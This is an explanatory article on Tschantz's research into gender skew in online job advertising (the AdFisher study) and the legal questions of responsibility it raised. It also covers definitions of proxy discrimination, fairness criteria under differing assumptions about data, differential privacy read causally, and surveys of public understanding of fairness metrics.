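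Datta and colleagues did not claim that real users typically had the same experience, or that anyone had broken a law. They wrote that no experiment can show that a difference in treatment is unjust, because that is a moral judgement. Their personal view was that this difference was unjust, because encouraging more men to seek highly paid work could widen the pay gap. They could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or an interaction between them caused the difference.

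### Publicity and a question about harm

Carnegie Mellon announced the findings in July 2015. In the university's account, *Questioning the Fairness of Targeting Ads Online*, Spice (2015) reported that "significantly fewer women than men" were shown the advertisements, although the experiment involved only simulated users. Spice did stress that nobody knew who or what was responsible, as did IEEE Spectrum's *Women Less Likely To Be Shown Ads for High-Paying Jobs*.

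The result about highly paid jobs came from 1,000 browsers and 43,393 advertisements. The Guardian's *Women less likely to be shown ads for high-paid jobs on Google* (2015) made the evidence sound much larger. It described 17,370 simulated job seekers who saw 600,000 advertisements, but those are the totals for all 21 experiments.

Google offered an innocent explanation in the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*, suggesting that other advertisers might have paid more to reach women. Another Carnegie Mellon release, *Fewer women than men are shown Google ads related to high-paying jobs* (2015), mentions that Google had recently started noting on the Ad Settings page that it was incomplete. It is unclear whether the study prompted that change.

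Tschantz and Anupam Datta presented the work on 14 January 2016 at PrivacyCon, a conference run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Tschantz said that outsiders could rigorously detect flows of information, "but we can't figure out why they happened", according to the official transcript, the FTC's *PrivacyCon Workshop* (2016). Tschantz also compared the gender result with the 80% rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law for detecting practices that disadvantage one group. Female browsers received the coaching advertisements only about 17% as often as male ones. But Tschantz did not claim illegal discrimination, because the service offered coaching, not a job.

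James Cooper, of George Mason University's law school, asked what harm this had done. He argued that perhaps one person in a thousand clicks on an advertisement, and that a woman who missed this one could still find work through others. Tschantz replied, according to the FTC's *PrivacyCon January 14, 2016 Segment 3 Transcript* (2016), that advertising also works through repetition, as Coca-Cola's does, so counting clicks misses part of its influence. He conceded that nobody could measure the exact harm, and that women might even have been better off without the advertised service, which had unimpressive customer reviews. But he argued that society has decided to treat men and women equally in employment, so unequal treatment is "in and of itself, a harm".

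Anupam Datta agreed with Cooper that one advertisement was not enough to change public policy. Datta thought researchers first needed to find out how common such cases were, and that companies should let them examine the systems from the inside.

### Who was responsible?

Datta's part of the talk covered several possible causes. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in Online Advertising*, developed that list with two legal researchers at Berkeley, Jael Makagon and Deirdre Mulligan:

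- Google could have programmed its system to favour men.
- The advertiser, the Barrett Group, could have targeted men, either directly or through characteristics that are more common among men.
- Other advertisers could have outbid the Barrett Group for women.
- Google's software could have learned from real users that men were more likely to click on this advertisement, or that women were more likely to click on others.

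The Barrett Group denied targeting by gender. It said it had sought experienced executives over 45 with high pay, most of whom would probably be men. But the simulated users behaved identically and had no age, salary or career. *Discrimination in Online Advertising* points out that if Google's system treated the male browsers as more likely to be executives, it must have learned that association from real people and applied it to browsers that differed only in their gender setting.

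The researchers also bought advertising to test what Google allowed. They targeted a housing advertisement using interests associated with gender, without selecting a gender. Google showed it more than 23,000 times in about a day, 75% of the time to men. This shows that an advertiser could have produced such a skew deliberately, but not that the Barrett Group did.

They concluded that the gender experiment had probably not uncovered a legal violation. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits job advertisements that indicate a preference for one sex, whatever the advertiser intended. But it covers only employers, employment agencies, labour organisations and joint labour-management committees. Neither Google nor a coaching service is likely to count as any of these.

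The Fair Housing Act similarly bans discriminatory housing advertisements, and its ban applies to everyone. If the same pattern appeared in housing advertisements, a platform would probably defend itself with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for content that others create. The 2018 paper argues that this defence can fail when an advertisement's wording is neutral. In that case, the choice of who receives the advertisement makes it illegal, so a platform that makes that choice has helped to create the illegal part.

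On this argument, Google would keep its protection if an advertiser used an optional setting to select men, because Google would only have provided a neutral tool. It could lose that protection if its own software learned to favour men. If other advertisers' bids caused the skew, the researchers would still hold Google responsible, since Google decides where each advertisement goes. That claim seems easier to dispute, because other companies choose those bids.

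The law is also hard to apply to online advertising because its test is whether an ordinary reader would see a preference. Anyone could see that a newspaper had separate columns of jobs for men and women, but a woman who never receives an online advertisement cannot read it for signs of a preference. The researchers replied that withholding information about a job or a home can do as much damage as an openly discriminatory advertisement. They cited housing regulations that already treat some choices about where to advertise as evidence of a preference.

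### Later evidence and a possible remedy

In *Algorithmic Bias* (2017), the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied a Facebook advertisement for careers in science and technology that reached more men than women, although its targeting and bids were neutral. They suspected that competition for young women's attention had made women more expensive to reach. Similar campaigns on three other platforms also reached more men. These findings make Google's outbidding explanation of the AdFisher result more plausible, but they don't show what happened in that case.

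Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues later studied how Facebook's delivery of advertisements can lead to biased outcomes. Data Responsibly (2022), a course reader, includes their 2019 study alongside the AdFisher paper. The coaching campaign in the AdFisher study almost vanished within two months of the first test, so measurements from 2014 cannot show how Google distributes job advertisements in 2026.

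If outbidding is the cause, an advertiser who wants to reach men and women equally cannot do so by ignoring gender. Nasr and Tschantz (2019), in *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions*, designed a way for such an advertiser to bid without any change to Google's auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The advertiser keeps the difference between the numbers of men and women reached within a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is one, the advertiser values each viewer at 20, and rivals bid 21 for women and 5 for men. If a woman and then two men come up for auction, the advertiser does better by bidding 22 for the woman. It loses 1 on her but can then show the advertisement to both men instead of only one, and it gains 15 from the second man. Nasr and Tschantz calculated the best bids with an MDP, the same kind of planning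 model Tschantz had used in the thesis. In simulations, the cost to the advertiser rose when women were scarce, while the auction house's revenue never fell by more than 0.7%. The simulations used real bids from Yahoo in 2002 and 2003, but these did not record viewers' gender, so Nasr and Tschantz had to invent the price differences between men and women. The method also requires the advertiser, or a company bidding on its behalf, to know or infer each viewer's gender, which creates a privacy problem.

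## How does Tschantz define discrimination, privacy and fairness?

The AdFisher experiments showed that a gender setting changed who saw an advertisement, but whether that counts as discrimination depends on the definition. Tschantz compared possible definitions in several later papers, many of them published during a large project funded by the US National Science Foundation. According to CPS-VO's *Accountable Information Use*, the project ran from July 2017 to May 2022 and aimed to make automated systems detect and explain their own violations of privacy and fairness. The investigators planned to audit systems in stages. An auditor would start with limited access and get more only after finding a possible violation that nobody could explain, which would protect the owner's trade secrets and the personal data in the system.

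The project received $3 million over five years. Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *Researchers Consider Ways To Add Fairness in Automated Systems* (Palepu, 2017), named Anupam Datta as the project's leader and Tschantz as a team member. *Cornell, Carnegie Researchers Aim to Hold Computers Accountable for Their Decisions* (Campus Technology, 2017) credited Cornell professors with leading the project and called Tschantz a principal investigator from ICSI.

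Campus Technology also quoted Tschantz as saying that "science cannot decide moral questions". Once ethics supplies a standard, Tschantz said, science can show how to enforce it, what its consequences are and how it compares with other standards. This is a view about what scientists can contribute, not a position on how governments should regulate AI. The papers mostly follow it, working out what each definition implies and leaving the choice to others. (A 2023 paper with Nitin Kohli came after the project had ended.)

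### What counts as a proxy?

When a lender is forbidden to consider race, deleting race from its data is rarely enough, because a machine learning program can often infer it from the remaining data, such as postcodes or taste in music. Almost everyone condemns this "proxy discrimination", but Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, showed that they disagree on how to define it.

Tschantz broke the existing definitions down into seven relationships between a protected attribute, a possible proxy and a model's output. The table applies them to a lender that uses postcodes.

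| Element | What it means for the lender |
|---|---|
| Capacity | Postcode predicts race |
| Proxy use | Postcode affects the credit score |
| Target unused | The model does not use race itself |
| Bottom-line impact | Credit scores differ by race |
| Consequential use | Using postcode causes that difference |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses postcode because it predicts race |
| Substitution | The model uses postcode because it cannot use race |

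For some writers, such as Cathy O'Neil, a feature is a proxy if it has capacity, meaning it correlates with a protected attribute. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), which Anupam Datta wrote with four others, also requires the model to use the feature. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz require capacity-induced use, meaning the feature must be useful to the decision-maker because it tracks the protected attribute.

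The same model can satisfy one of these definitions and violate another. Imagine two cities, each with a northern postcode where 80% of borrowers are white and 20% are Black, and a southern postcode with the reverse. In both cities, 6% of northern borrowers and 9% of southern borrowers default. In the first city, a factory closure has hurt everyone in the south equally, so race makes no difference within a postcode. In the second city, 5% of white borrowers and 10% of Black borrowers default wherever they live, so the postcodes' default rates differ only because of their racial makeup.

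A lender that knows only postcodes sees the same data in both cities and builds the same model. If using a feature correlated with race is enough, both models discriminate by proxy. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, only the second city's model does, because that is the only city where postcode predicts default by revealing race. Yet borrowers get the same scores in either city, so someone who cares mainly about outcomes has little reason to treat the two cases differently.

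An auditor could try to distinguish the cities by adding race to the data and retraining the model. The retrained model should keep relying on postcode in the first city and switch to race in the second. But Tschantz warned that this test can fail when two features predict equally well. One common type of regression then divides the weight between them, so an auditor could conclude that either feature is a proxy for the other.

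Every definition has trouble with some cases. A genetic test for the sickle-cell trait correlates with race, but it seems odd to call it a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia. Correlation also depends on the population. A feature might have no correlation with race worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta, and an auditor would have to decide which population to use.

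Stricter definitions of a proxy exclude some cases that look like proxies. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* requires the proxy and the protected attribute to predict each other. Under this definition, a locker number in a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women isn't a proxy for sex, because the number reveals a person's sex but sex doesn't reveal the number. Another group of researchers requires the protected attribute to be a possible cause of the proxy. That excludes the case of an employer who screens out people with high health costs by asking whether applicants will gather shopping carts. Willingness to gather carts predicts low health costs, but neither causes the other, because both result from good health.

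Even "use" has several meanings. Suppose a model adds two numbers, and raising the first by one causes the second to fall by one. An auditor who changes the first number will see the output change if they hold the second fixed, but not if they let the second respond as it would in reality.

Tschantz concluded that no set of these elements is clearly both necessary and sufficient. The case for calling something proxy discrimination gets stronger as more of them hold, and as they hold more strongly, but there is no natural cutoff. Researchers who try to define and eliminate proxy discrimination must either choose an artificially narrow meaning or prohibit almost all classification. Tschantz still considered the term useful as a name for a group of related concerns.

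That conclusion is hard to dispute as a description of the literature, but it doesn't give courts a rule for deciding cases. US law prohibits some employment practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, even if the employer didn't intend the harm. It makes an exception for business necessity, and several of the legal scholars Tschantz cites expect an accurate predictive model to qualify. Others would require the employer to explain why its model isn't merely using a proxy for race.

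In legal scholarship, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) adopts Tschantz's framework, taking capacity and use as the two main elements, to argue that "inherent direct discrimination" can be understood as a type of proxy discrimination. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) agreed that there is no clear legal test and proposed a comparative one, which favours the decision tool with the weakest total "proxy power". This test needs no immediate cutoff, and lawmakers could add caps later as they learn more. But it still requires an agreed measure of proxy power, and Tschantz's survey found many ways to measure capacity alone.

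### Fairness under different worldviews

Researchers also disagree about how to test a model for unfair results. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, compared three common tests:

- **Demographic parity:** the model gives a positive result to the same share of each group.
- **Equalized odds:** the model has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for each group.
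- **Predictive parity:** among people with the same prediction, the same share of each group turns out to have the predicted outcome.

Tschantz and Samuel Yeom of Carnegie Mellon argued that people may choose different tests of fairness because they make different assumptions about the data. For example, a court that wants to know who will commit another crime has records only of who was caught. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the records exaggerate how often that group reoffends.

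They took two opposing assumptions, or "worldviews", from earlier researchers. Under "We're All Equal", the groups do not differ in the attribute that matters, here actual reoffending. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the records are accurate. Yeom and Tschantz then defined disparity amplification, which occurs when the model's results differ between groups by more than the groups really differ. For a yes-or-no prediction, the condition is

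|Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0] − Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1]| > |Pr[Y′ = 1 | Z = 0] − Pr[Y′ = 1 | Z = 1]|,

where Ŷ is the model's prediction, Y′ is the true attribute and Z is the group.

Suppose the records show that 40% of group A and 20% of group B reoffended. In each group, a model flags 80% of the recorded reoffenders and 10% of everyone else, so it satisfies equalized odds. It flags 38% of group A and 24% of group B, a gap of 14 percentage points. Whether the model is fair depends on how much of the recorded 20-point gap reflects a real difference in reoffending.

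| Share of the recorded gap that is real | Real gap | Model's gap | Disparity amplification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 20 points | 14 points | No |
| Half | 10 points | 14 points | Yes |
| None | 0 points | 14 points | Yes |

Yeom and Tschantz proved that a model that satisfies equalized odds never amplifies a disparity if the records are accurate, though it can if they are inaccurate. Demographic parity always prevents amplification because it allows no gap between the groups, but it reduces accuracy if the groups really differ. If the real gap is 20 points, a model that flags both groups equally often can be right at most 90% of the time, averaged over the two groups.

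Predictive parity gives no such protection under either worldview. A model can satisfy it while flagging almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other. Yeom and Tschantz saw this lack of protection as a reason to prefer equalized odds, since the two criteria are incompatible.

Neither worldview is likely to be exactly true, so they added a number, α, for the share of the recorded gap that is real. A model passes their "α-disparity test" if its gap is at most α times the recorded one. The model above passes if α is at least 0.7. The test reduces accuracy if α is set too low and can miss amplification if α is set too high.

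Usually nobody can measure the true attribute, so nobody can calculate α from the data. Yeom and Tschantz suggested setting α through social research and public dialogue. People who argue about which test to use could then argue instead about how biased the records are, which is at least partly a factual question.

A model that does not amplify disparity is not necessarily fair. It could flag both groups equally often but be right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. Yeom and Tschantz therefore treated amplification as a reason to investigate. They chose not to offer an algorithm for removing it, because that would not address the underlying cause and might introduce another kind of discrimination. A version of the paper appeared in 2021 as *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*.

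### Differential privacy and cause and effect

Tschantz's work on privacy also concerns a disagreement about assumptions. Differential privacy is a guarantee that one person's data changes the probability of any published result only slightly. An algorithm A, which usually adds random noise to its results, has this property if

Pr[A(d) = o] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(d′) = o]

for every result o and every two databases d and d′ that differ in one person's entry. A smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, changing one entry can multiply the probability of a result by at most about 1.11.

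Some researchers claimed that differential privacy implicitly assumes that people's data are unrelated, or that an attacker already knows every entry but one. Others, including its inventors, denied that it makes either assumption. In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) traced the dispute to the difference between correlation and causation.

In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Byron's answer also reveals something about Ada's genes, so the published result could reflect two answers that bear on her health. Limiting what the result reveals about Ada requires an extra assumption, such as that different people's data are unrelated.

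But if someone changes only the answer that Ada submits, Byron's answer stays the same, so the probability of any result changes by a factor of at most 1.11. If Ada had been born with different genes, both answers might have differed, and the factor could reach about 1.22. Differential privacy limits the effect of the submitted answer, not of the underlying fact. Tschantz and colleagues proved that the standard definition is equivalent to limiting the effect of changing any one answer, whatever the population and however its members' data are related.

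This proof shows that the definition of differential privacy doesn't need unrelated data. A critic could accept the proof and still find the guarantee too weak, because many people want privacy to stop others from learning sensitive facts about them. Tschantz and colleagues gave the example of a program that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. If its makers trained it with differential privacy, no participant's photograph would have much effect on it, but anyone could still use it on a participant or a stranger. Refusing to take part would hardly help a worried person, who would have to persuade other people to refuse too.

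Differential privacy also requires deciding what counts as a person's data. If Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, their connection to each other exists because of Bob, but the usual versions of differential privacy for networks don't treat it as Bob's data. Tschantz and colleagues argued that a causal model would at least make such choices explicit, but acknowledged that social processes are hard to model accurately.

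The causal reading also connects this work to Tschantz's earlier experiments. When ε is zero, differential privacy is the same as noninterference, so the methods for testing whether a website uses a piece of information could also test a company's claim to provide differential privacy. The paper, published in 2020, recommends such tests for systems whose code outsiders can't inspect.

Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, extended the comparison to discrimination law. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where someone suffers because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, where a group suffers disproportionately. The three researchers simplified both, leaving out intent and legal exceptions, and matched each with a privacy property:

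| | Correlation | Causation |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Disparate impact | Disparate treatment |
| Privacy | Attackers learn nothing new from the result | Differential privacy |

The mathematics is the same in each column, so a result about privacy can become one about discrimination. For example, computer scientists had proved that any useful publication could let some attacker with the right background knowledge learn something sensitive. The corresponding result is that nobody can guarantee that every possible subgroup is free of disparate impact. The match is incomplete because privacy often concerns what someone knows, while discrimination concerns what someone does.

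### What the public thinks and understands

Tschantz also worked with researchers at the University of Maryland on two surveys of public opinion. *Exploring User Perceptions of Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (Plane, Redmiles and colleagues, 2017) presented 2,086 people with scenarios in which some users received better advertisements than others. Overall, 44% of respondents were moderately or very concerned. They objected significantly more when an advertiser had explicitly targeted a demographic group than when the difference resulted from users' online behaviour.

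Respondents did not care whether a human or an algorithm was responsible. Plane and colleagues concluded that companies might not reassure anyone by blaming the algorithm, and that policies should address discriminatory advertising whatever its origin. But people may be less troubled by discrimination that uses online behaviour as a proxy for gender or race, though it is harder to detect.

In the second study, *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) examined whether people understand the fairness tests that researchers propose. They first explained demographic parity to 147 people as a rule for a decision-maker, such as a hiring manager. On average, the participants answered 6.2 of nine questions correctly.

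In the main survey, 349 people each received one of four hiring rules: demographic parity, equalized odds, or one of two versions of "equal opportunity", which equalises only one type of error. The average score was 53% of the maximum. Most of the original questions had only two possible answers, so people could have earned much of that score by guessing. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school, after allowing for the rule they received. Saha and colleagues worried that the people most exposed to biased systems might be least able to object to them.

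The hardest rule required employers to reject the same share of qualified men as of qualified women. Scores for it were 11 points lower than for demographic parity, and several participants said they didn't understand why an employer would reject qualified candidates at all. The wording may be part of the problem, because requiring employers to hire the same share of qualified men and women is mathematically the same rule and probably easier to follow.

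The scores for different rules are less comparable than they appear. The nine questions did not work well together as a single measure in the main survey, so Saha and colleagues dropped different ones for each rule. They kept only four for the hardest rule and seven or eight for the others, so some of the difference in scores could come from the choice of questions.

People who understood a rule better tended to like it less, though the correlation in the main survey was only 0.11. Saha and colleagues suggested that these people may have noticed the trade-offs that any such rule involves.
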